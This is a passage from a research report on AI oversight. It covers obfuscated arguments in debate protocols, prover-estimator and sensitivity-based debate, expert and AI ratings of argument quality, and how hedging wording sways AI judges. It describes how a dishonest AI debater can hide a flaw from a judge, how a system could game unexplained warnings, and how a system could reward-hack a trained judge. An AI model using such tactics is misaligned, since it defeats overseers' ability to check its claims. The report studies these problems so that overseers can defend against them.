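The honest debater knows that F is false, so there must be a mistake somewhere. But if the judge asks about any particular step, the debater can honestly say only that it is 99.2% likely to be right. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong 92% of the time.

A sound argument can look much like a flawed one. Suppose it has 100 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of every step. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, the arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to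 be at least 99% confident about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

A judge who checks an argument one step at a time may be about 99% sure of each step, whether the whole argument is sound or certain to contain a mistake. If the argument is sound, the honest debater says that flaws are unlikely enough to trust it, and the dishonest debater says the opposite. They swap claims if it contains a mistake.

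Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number, and a quick test shows that it has smaller factors but doesn't find them. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be wrong, but if the honest debater could say which, they would be well on the way to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also say that some step in the proof is wrong without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice. A judge might accept that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would mean more than the honest debater's failure to find a factor. They could see no such difference in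 the physics arguments.

They conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. This requires the argument to be either short enough for the checks to reach a single bad step, or robust enough to be wrong only if many steps are bad. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as something debate needed.

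### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

In the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post, a reader suggests that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The respondent agrees that this is the obvious next step but doubts it would work, because the honest debater may only be able to say that, after many physics problems, one approach feels clean and another feels as if it will get messy. The respondent adds that debate probably isn't very good at supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from reasoning step by step.

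The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit. People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but usually can't say how they do it. infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes the best-known summary of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi explained that we rely on particulars while attending to the whole they make up, and that a particular loses its meaning when we focus entirely on it. If so, experts asked for their reasons may list features that had little to do with how they reached their judgment.

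Barnes and Christiano ran into the same difficulty when they considered identifying an argument as obfuscated if it wasn't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion. An honest debater who relied on intuition would also have to construct an argument afterwards, because the judge doesn't share the intuition. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down a justification that a layperson could verify.

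AI systems learn much of what they know from patterns in data, so they may know many things that are hard to argue for. In a comment on a later post, Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing examples of translated text. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument that the translation is right.

Tacit knowledge can still be tested. An overseer who wants to know whether someone can recognize faces can show them photographs and count the mistakes, without asking for an explanation. A good record on questions with known answers is evidence that the next answer is right, even if that answer comes with no argument. A filter based only on the argument would discard this evidence. The record is less helpful if the next question is of a different kind, or if the system has a reason to answer it dishonestly.

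### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier forms of recursive debate, one player broke a claim into subclaims and the opponent had to pick out a false one. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the task of finding the flaw away from the opponent. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends the answer. Her opponent Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely claims are to be true.

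Each round goes roughly like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A scoring rule compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with what the new probabilities imply. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
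5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining claim is true. If Bob gave the claim a probability of 0.6, Alice said that was too low, and the claim is judged true, Alice gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.4. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which increases with the probability Bob gives her answer. The stakes rise each round, so a player can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

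In the obfuscated argument with 128 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This implies that the conclusion is false and that each step has a 127/128 probability of being right. Alice can then pick a step and say Bob's probability is too low. She gains 1/128 if the step is right and loses 127/128 if it is wrong. Neither she nor Bob knows where the flaw is, so her expected gain is zero and she no longer benefits from the flaw being hidden.

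But a dishonest Bob can do the same thing to an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps of her argument are right and the conclusion depends on every one. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 1% chance of being that step, which would make the conclusion certainly false. Whichever step Alice picks, his probability is off by only 0.01, so he faces almost no penalty for denying a true conclusion.

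Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

A low ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. The table gives ρ for three arguments. In the last two, the claim is that most of the 99 studies on some question support an answer.

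| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, all of which must hold | 1 of the 100 steps | 100 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the answer | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the answer | 17 of the 66 | about 4 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with *d* levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, an honest Alice expects a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

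$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

where η can be as small as one likes if Bob does more computation. Lying therefore lowers Alice's reward, and Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than she has, provided that each claim splits into only a few subclaims. The second result doesn't require stability, so Bob can beat a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable and nobody can find the flaw.

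The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest answer to a particular question could still win. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a method that would need the true answers to run, so in practice training would have to find him. The current version corrects an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, which came from a different definition of stability.

The protocol leaves out true claims whose only workable arguments are unstable, even when both players know that the claim is true. A long mathematical proof is one example, because one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most questions are either mathematical, with formal proofs that a computer can check, or empirical, with answers that many pieces of evidence can support. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that enough independent evidence makes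 a stable argument possible, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. An argument based on ten studies that all used the same faulty instrument would look more stable than it is.

In the comments there, Barnes praises the technical work but says it doesn't solve the examples in the original post about obfuscated arguments. Barnes had always seen the problem as telling some honest arguments apart from dishonest ones. An overseer can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then ignores the honest ones too. The comment was about the earlier definition of stability, but the corrected definition still excludes long chains in which every step must hold.

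A cleverer set of rules probably won't recover these claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler procedure. Alice gives subclaims and answers. If her argument is more sensitive to mistakes than the rules allow, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the structure of her argument, and they debate that one next. In the example with 66 supporting studies, if the majority is against her, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds a mistake about a quarter of the time.

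With three levels like that, one debate has at least about a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, and 190 debates catch it about 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³ judgments, or nearly a million. If there are three levels of 100 steps and every step must hold, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate falls to one in a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Unlike prover-estimator debate, their protocol works for each individual question.

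The sensitivity rule filters arguments by their form and is backed by a proof. Bob can apply it without knowing whether any subclaim is true, since he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. The rule is useful because someone then checks a subclaim, and the argument's structure ensures that the check has a decent chance of exposing a lie. But the rule excludes true claims as well as false ones if their arguments are too sensitive.

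Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can learn prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play it on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% in the smallest model without clearly improving, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't consider this a refutation of the theory. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the experiment didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments.

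### What rules of good argument leave out

The protocols above assume that a claim has an argument with parts, and that the difficulty is in checking those parts. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* questions whether real arguments have that structure. Alexander always turns down grant applications for tools that split arguments into premises and conclusions so that skeptics can attack the weak links.

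One of the essay's examples is the premise that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone agreed on this, it wouldn't follow that lockdowns were bad. That would depend on how large the harm and the benefits were and how to weigh them, and some people would object on civil-rights grounds regardless. Alexander also recalls a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. The closest the panel came to an answer was that some people give a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually have. Neither side could point to a false premise in the other's argument.

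Alexander adds that supposed fallacies often carry information. It is technically an ad hominem to reject the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's claims about the Sandy Hook school shooting because he is unreliable, but this is a sensible shortcut for someone who hasn't studied the details. A filter that penalizes ad hominems would discard the speaker's track record, and the same kind of evidence could support a true claim that nobody can explain.

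The essay draws on Alexander's experience with about a dozen failed projects, not on measurements. Some of its reasons for pessimism, such as the difficulty of finding people who want to argue carefully online, don't apply to AI debaters. Its point about weighing evidence also applies to them, because a judge can check every premise and still not know how much weight to give each one.

Some political theorists have objected to rules of good argument because those rules exclude some people. In deliberative democracy, citizens settle disagreements by offering each other reasons. Sanders (1997) opposes this in *Against Deliberation*, while admitting that doing so seems irrational. According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and Iris Young both argue that allowing only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups that communicate in other ways, such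 as through emotional speech or rhetoric.

This is mainly an objection about fairness, but it bears on truth if the excluded people know things that others don't. A patient may be right that a new drug is causing harm and still be unable to name a mechanism, define the symptom or propose a test. If the clinic's AI system passes on only well-posed complaints, the doctor won't hear about it. A language model could help the patient rewrite the complaint, though it would give the same help to someone whose complaint was mistaken. (Reviewers' treatment of papers in imperfect English raises a similar problem, which comes up under peer review.)

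### Why an overseer might reject them anyway

An overseer who accepts claims without a checkable argument has no protection against a system that makes claims up. The system can write "I can't explain it, but I'm sure" as easily about a false claim as about a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend their stability condition on these grounds. Their protocol can't distinguish true from false claims when the arguments are unstable, so it rejects both, which they describe as erring on the side of safety.

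The strength of this defense depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If a false pass does *C* times as much damage as a false rejection, the overseer should accept a claim only when its probability of being true is above *C*/(1 + *C*). Suppose 90% of a system's unexplained claims have turned out to be true. The overseer should accept the next one if a false pass is 5 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 83%, but not if it is 20 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 95%. The 90% rate may also fall once training starts to reward unexplained claims.

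Rejecting a claim because it is poorly argued can also be dangerous. If an AI system recommends an unusual bridge design and can't explain why it would hold, the engineers lose little by building an ordinary one. If it warns that an existing bridge is about to fail and can't explain why, ignoring the warning could kill people. The engineers might close the bridge for a day and inspect it without accepting that the warning is true. But they couldn't do that every time, and a system that learned that unexplained warnings lead to closures could get any bridge closed.

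## Expert ratings of argument quality

An overseer who can't tell whether a claim is true could ask an expert how good the argument for it is, or use an AI judge trained to answer as an expert would. Researchers have collected ratings of arguments for years, partly to train software to grade arguments. They first had to define a good argument.

Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) proposed a widely used scheme in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* that divides argument quality into three parts, drawn from logic, rhetoric and the theory of discussion. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, and reasonable if it helps settle the issue in a way the audience would accept, which includes dealing with counterarguments. Clarity and arrangement, the features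 closest to what this report calls form, are part of effectiveness, along with credibility, emotional appeal and an appropriate style.

The scheme has no separate rating for truth. The closest quality is cogency, which requires premises that are rational to believe. But what is rational to believe depends on what the reader knows, so a jury can hear a cogent argument for convicting an innocent person. Effectiveness is further from truth, since an argument for a false claim becomes more effective as it misleads more people. So when someone reports that an AI judge agrees with human ratings of argument quality, it matters which of these qualities the raters had in mind.

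### The rated-arguments dataset

Many earlier datasets had crowd workers give a single score to arguments one or two sentences long. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had researchers rate longer arguments on several dimensions. The arguments address what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will or what makes a voting system fair. Nobody has access to the right answers or an agreed method of finding them, but people can make progress by considering arguments.

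The project depends on the idea that judging an argument is easier than judging its conclusion. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it can't handle infinite amounts of happiness. Nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is right, but most people could agree that Bob's objection is hard to answer and that it isn't central. They could also agree that it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her proposal to finite cases.

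The dataset, later named Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs positions, which are statements or arguments, with critiques that try to refute them. The 2025 version had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other people rated some. Rating a critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes when the critique was also short.

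Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater has to decide |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down what it means |
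| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength matter most, and raters multiply them. If a reader starts out fully believing the position, a critique with centrality *c* and strength *s* should lower that belief to 1 − *cs*. Multiplying keeps a critique from getting credit for refuting a point that doesn't matter. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that perfect memory makes AI agents potentially very dangerous. The critique is that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make them dangerous, and it gives the example of a harmless agent that remembers a lot. This may completely refute the claim that such agents are necessarily dangerous, but that claim isn't part of the position, so the critique's centrality is very low.

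The rubric separates form from substance more carefully than most. A critique gets the same strength score whether it says a claim is wrong or may be wrong, as long as the reasons are the same. (The next section covers judges who do react to hedges.) The rubric also distinguishes clarity from legibility, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity even if it is hard to follow at first. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because of obfuscated arguments.

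Form still affects the overall score, which raters reach by multiplying centrality by strength and then adjusting. Under the rubric, insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in an unclear, rambling text full of errors might get 0.5 instead of 1. An overseer who accepted everything above 0.55 would then accept the middling critique and reject the perfect refutation. Because bad writing can halve a correct critique's score while good writing can't do much for a worthless one, a filter based on the overall score would be more likely to wrongly reject a critique because of its form than to wrongly pass one.

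Correctness is the dimension closest to truth, but raters have to verify empirical claims only when that is easy. Otherwise they can enter how likely they think the claim is to be true. A critique can also be entirely correct and have no strength, if its claims don't bear on the position.

The rubric gives no credit to some real evidence. A critique that says only that most philosophers reject dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) has a strength of 0, because the rubric counts only arguments about the subject itself. This makes sense for rating arguments, but someone who wanted to know whether dualism was true could reasonably give some weight to what philosophers think. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about a speaker's reliability in his defense of ad hominem arguments, described in the previous section.

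### A clear critique that fails

One position in the dataset claims to solve an old problem in ethics, which is whether facts about how things are can ever imply how people ought to act. It goes like this:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Both premises look like plain statements of fact, and the conclusion follows from them. Two of the critiques accept that the logic is valid but deny that the argument gets from "is" to "ought". The first says that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The second, Critique 3 in the dataset, says that the problem is premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

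The first critique is wrong. Premise 1 reports what somebody believes, and a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The word "ought" appears only in the description of the belief.

The table shows the averages of three raters' scores, and the scores Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique.

| | "Premise 1 contains an ought": experts | Same critique: Claude Opus 4 | "Premise 2 is a moral claim": experts |
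|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

A filter based on form would be unable to distinguish the two critiques. They open in almost the same words, each faults one premise, and neither is padded. The experts gave them nearly identical scores on every dimension that doesn't depend on correctness, and rated the bad critique slightly clearer.

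Opus 4 agreed with the experts on all of those dimensions. It wrote that premise 1 is grammatically a description of a belief, but also that the premise hides moral content, which it called a "well-known fallacy". People who try to derive "ought" from "is" often do hide an "ought" in a premise, so the model may have repeated a familiar objection without checking that it applied to this premise. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing the model examples first prevented some of these failures but not all.

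Even the good critique gives little evidence about whether the position's conclusion is true. It completely refutes this argument for getting from "is" to "ought", but another argument might work.

### How far the experts agree

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between them. For any critique that the human rater found reasonably clear, it is

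$$0.5\,|\Delta_{\text{overall}}|+0.2\,|\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{clarity}}|+0.1\,|\Delta_{\text{correctness}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{dead weight}}|+0.05\,|\Delta_{\text{single issue}}|$$

where each Δ is the difference between the two scores. Opus 4's ratings of the failed critique differ from Cooper's by 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, with nothing added for clarity, dead weight or single issue.

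Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average across the 209 critiques that both had rated. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.208. The two other researchers who had each rated more than a hundred critiques were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

The researchers also ran a more careful test with 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. The raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

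Some of the early disagreement came from haste. Cooper's first ratings of these critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. Cooper then reviewed them before the discussion, with AI ratings available for comparison, and the difference fell to 0.077. Cooper thought the second look had helped much more than the AI ratings. A second reading can apparently remove a fair amount of error from even an expert's first impression of an argument.

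In one case, the raters largely agreed on a critique's strength but held opposite views about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments separately from conclusions. It also shows that such ratings are limited as evidence of truth, because some of those raters had to be wrong about the conclusion, and nobody could determine which ones from the critique's agreed strength.

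Three large disagreements survived the discussion. One was over a critique of the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critique was that it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Three of the raters scored it between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, and Cooper gave it 0.35. All four found it clear, but they differed about how convincing the comparison was, which depends on whether a reader shares the intuitions behind it.

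Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. The people in the test had worked on the same project and knew the same rubric, so they could share blind spots, and a flaw they all missed would not lower their agreement. Agreement between experts is good evidence that they are measuring the same thing, and if they are good at finding flaws, a high rating is some evidence that an argument has no obvious ones. But a dataset whose questions have no known answers cannot show how often highly rated arguments have true conclusions.

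An AI judge could also do well by recognizing the writer's style, because model-written critiques were disproportionately weak and long critiques by the researchers themselves were almost always strong. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique (except in some early ratings), but they could often tell when a language model had. They might also have been harder on text that sounded like a language model, although the study doesn't test for this.

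### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined the dataset with two other benchmarks into a single score for AI models, where 0 is random guessing. The work is a collaboration between Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, and Anthropic.

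LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the LMCA results, says the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85.

The other two benchmarks, ACCoRD and DTBench, each contribute 20% of the index. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. A perfect score on each is about 100, so the estimated ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

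As of August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 (±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate in about a year. In September METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, included LMCA in its safety tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and used it again three weeks later for Claude Opus 5.5. Both evaluations focused mainly on how much the model could speed up AI research.

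Only DTBench, which makes up a fifth of the index, compares a model's answers with known correct ones. It is nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 got 98% of its questions right. The index also measures consistency, which is necessary for having only true beliefs, but a model can be consistently wrong. The rest of the score measures agreement with the experts.

A correlation also doesn't measure some errors that would matter to an overseer. Suppose a judge rated every critique halfway between the experts' rating and 1, so that worthless critiques got 0.5, middling ones 0.75 and perfect ones 1. The judge's ratings would correlate perfectly with the experts', but an overseer who accepted anything rated 0.5 or more would accept every critique in the dataset. Before using such a judge as a filter, the overseer would have to choose a cutoff by measuring how many good and bad critiques pass it.

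### Training a judge on the ratings

Researchers can train a model on the experts' ratings instead of prompting it to imitate the experts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The model is prompted for a single digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by the probability it gives each one. For example, if it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 3, the rating is 6. Training moved the probabilities toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating, so it penalized near misses only slightly.

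The researchers measured the judge's error on pairs of critiques of the same position. The error is zero if the judge ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two scores. Reversing critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02.

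They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original on the test set every time. It closed about half the gap between the original and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.076, and in a follow-up, training for four times as many passes through the data reduced it to 0.053.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers counted the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower but the model rated 0.9 or higher.

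| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more by the original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

An obvious explanation is that the original model gave some critiques false passes because of the fluent, confident style of AI writing, and that training corrected this. But the numbers are small (about 17 of 58 critiques against 4 of 42), and a rough 95% interval for the difference is 5 to 34 percentage points.

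The averages also suggest that authorship is a minor part of the problem. The original model gave worthless human-written critiques an average of 0.62, at least half a point more than they deserved. It overrated model-written critiques by only 0.10 more. Fluency could still explain the overrating of both kinds, since the people who wrote bad critiques for this dataset may have written them fluently.

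The 29% may also be due to how the critiques were selected. When Cooper and colleagues added model-written critiques to the dataset, they favored ones that their best AI judges disagreed about, and included some that those judges had wrongly rated highly. So the worthless model-written critiques in the dataset are more likely than average to fool an AI judge. Suppose Qwen would give 0.9 or more to 10% of all worthless critiques, whoever wrote them. Selection would then produce the 29% if the worthless model-written critiques that fooled Qwen were about 3.7 times as likely to enter the dataset as those that didn't. The researchers consider the selection fairly weak, because nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular. But AI judges may well make similar mistakes, so a factor of 3.7 seems possible.

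To test whether style explained the high ratings, the researchers rewrote the critiques. If the wording had caused them, changing it should have lowered the ratings. The ratings hardly changed for either the trained model or the original model before training, and the trained model kept its advantage.

Results for Mandarin translations were less clear because the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions. The follow-up suggests that the training was too short. On the division the researchers retested, the error in Mandarin fell from 0.098 to 0.084 with normal training and to 0.055 with longer training.

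Some features of form would survive both rewriting and translation. A rephrased version of the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument would still be short, name one premise and make a definite accusation. A judge that rewards these features would look just as stable as one that follows the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that a model could be using superficial cues that survive a paraphrase. A better test would keep the structure and change the substance, for example by having the critique blame premise 2 instead of premise 1. The two Aunt Dahlia critiques are nearly such a pair, and the dataset could supply more.

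So specific wording is probably not the main reason for the 29%. Selection or deeper features of form could still explain it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The 0% after training may partly reflect a model that learned to avoid high ratings, since the average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was only a little above 0.3. This can't be the full explanation, because the order of the critiques also improved, and lowering every rating wouldn't improve it. But a judge that never gives a rating of 0.9 or higher would have no false passes at that cutoff and would also reject every excellent critique, which the table wouldn't show because it includes only worthless ones.

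The researchers hope to use judges like this one to train models to argue better, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The critiques in this test came from authors who weren't trying to score well with the trained judge. Later sections cover what happens when a system is trained to score well with it.

### Explanations of forecasts

Forecasts let researchers compare the quality of an explanation with the truth, because the outcome eventually becomes known. In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for events such as elections and wars, often with a written explanation, and the organizers score the probabilities against the outcomes.

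In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2022) used software to compare these explanations across forecasters ranging from online crowd workers to "superforecasters", who have exceptional records. The best forecasters' explanations were more likely to weigh conflicting considerations and try to reconcile them. They also used more comparison classes, looking at how often similar events had happened before.

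In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied forecasts from the website Good Judgment Open and financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, and found a connection between forecasters' language and their skill in both. They measured how uncertain, readable and emotional the writing was. A model given only the language could predict which forecasters were more skilled.

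This is some of the best evidence that how people argue is related to whether they are right. But it is mostly about people's skill over many forecasts, which can be much easier to predict than whether one forecast is right. Suppose half of forecasters are skilled and pick the right outcome 80% of the time, the other half pick it 70% of the time, and an overseer can tell from an explanation which kind of forecaster wrote it 70% of the time. A forecast that seems to come from a skilled forecaster is then right 77% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 70%), and one that doesn't is right 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, but if the overseer sometimes misidentifies forecasters, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of explanation will always be smaller than the gap between the two kinds of forecaster.

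The features also differ in how easy they are to fake. "On the other hand" takes no effort to write. A comparison class takes some work to find, and an overseer can check whether incumbents won eight of the last ten similar elections. But the author chooses the class, so someone who wants to predict a win can count only elections held during economic growth, and every number in the explanation will still be accurate.

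Karvetski and colleagues also found that training and teamwork, which made forecasters more accurate, made their explanations more like those of the best forecasters. This suggests that the features of those explanations come partly from better thinking and aren't just a habit of talented people. It doesn't show that adding the features improves thinking. Telling forecasters to mention a comparison class might improve their thinking if they then look for one, but it might only add a sentence to the explanation.

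The tournaments scored forecasters on their probabilities, so the forecasters had little reason to make a poor forecast look well argued. In terms of the earlier example with 1,000 claims, these studies measure how informative good form is before anyone starts polishing. A language model rewarded for its explanations would have such a reason, and it has presumably read enough good forecasts to imitate them. An experimenter could reward a model for how its explanations are rated, without scoring its probabilities, and then check whether the highly rated forecasts still come true more often.

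Once enough of a system's forecasts have resolved, an overseer can score them and doesn't need to look for signs of skill in the explanations. Zong, Ritter and Hovy suggest that their method could help identify good forecasters before they have a long record. It could also help with a new AI system, as long as nobody had trained the system to write like a good forecaster.

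## Experiments that change the wording and keep the claim

The studies of forecasters compared explanations that differed in many ways at once, so they can't show how a judge reacts to any one feature. Studies of which answers AI judges prefer have the same limitation. In *JudgeProfile*, a trait labeled "qualification" matched the preferred answer about as often as assertiveness did, which a preference for confident wording alone wouldn't explain. Perhaps better answers are firmer on some points and more qualified on others.

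An experimenter can separate the wording from the quality of the answer like this:

1. Take an answer that is known to be right or wrong.
2. Write a second version that differs only in one feature, for example by putting "I'm not sure, but" in front.
3. Give both versions to the judge and compare the verdicts.

If the verdicts differ consistently, the wording caused the difference. This shows that the judge responds to wording, but not whether hedged answers are usually wrong. It may not even show that the judge made a mistake. A judge who can't check the answer, unlike one who has the answer key, may be right to treat "I'm not sure" as a reason for doubt.

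Changing a hedge without changing the claim is also hard, because a hedge carries some of the claim's meaning. The experiments below are designed to avoid this problem, with mixed success.

### What a hedge does to an AI judge's verdict

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests AI judges in this way. The researchers took the 20 confident phrases and 20 hedges that language models used most often, such as "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". They had GPT-4o insert these phrases into existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally.

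In the first of two tasks, the judge sees a factual question, the correct answer and another system's answer, and says whether that system's answer is correct. GPT-4 gave 844 correct answers and 156 wrong ones, and the table shows how often four judges accepted them.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, confident | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
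| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 18% | 17% | 11% |

Four judges accepted fewer answers when the answers were hedged, whether or not they were correct. Hedging therefore reduced false passes and increased false rejections, as a stricter standard would. Because most of the answers were correct, hedging added more errors than it removed. GPT-4o rejected about 160 more correct answers and only about 10 more wrong ones. A fifth, GPT-4-turbo, changed its acceptance rates by only a few points.

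Llama-3-8B accepted 48% of the hedged correct answers and 53% of the plain wrong ones, even though it was given the correct answer. This comparison matters most for honesty because an honest system that admits its doubts may have to compete with a system that never does.

In the second task, the judge sees a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction and has to pick the correct one. GPT-4o picked correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response had an added phrase. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when only the correct response was hedged, and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one was. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%.

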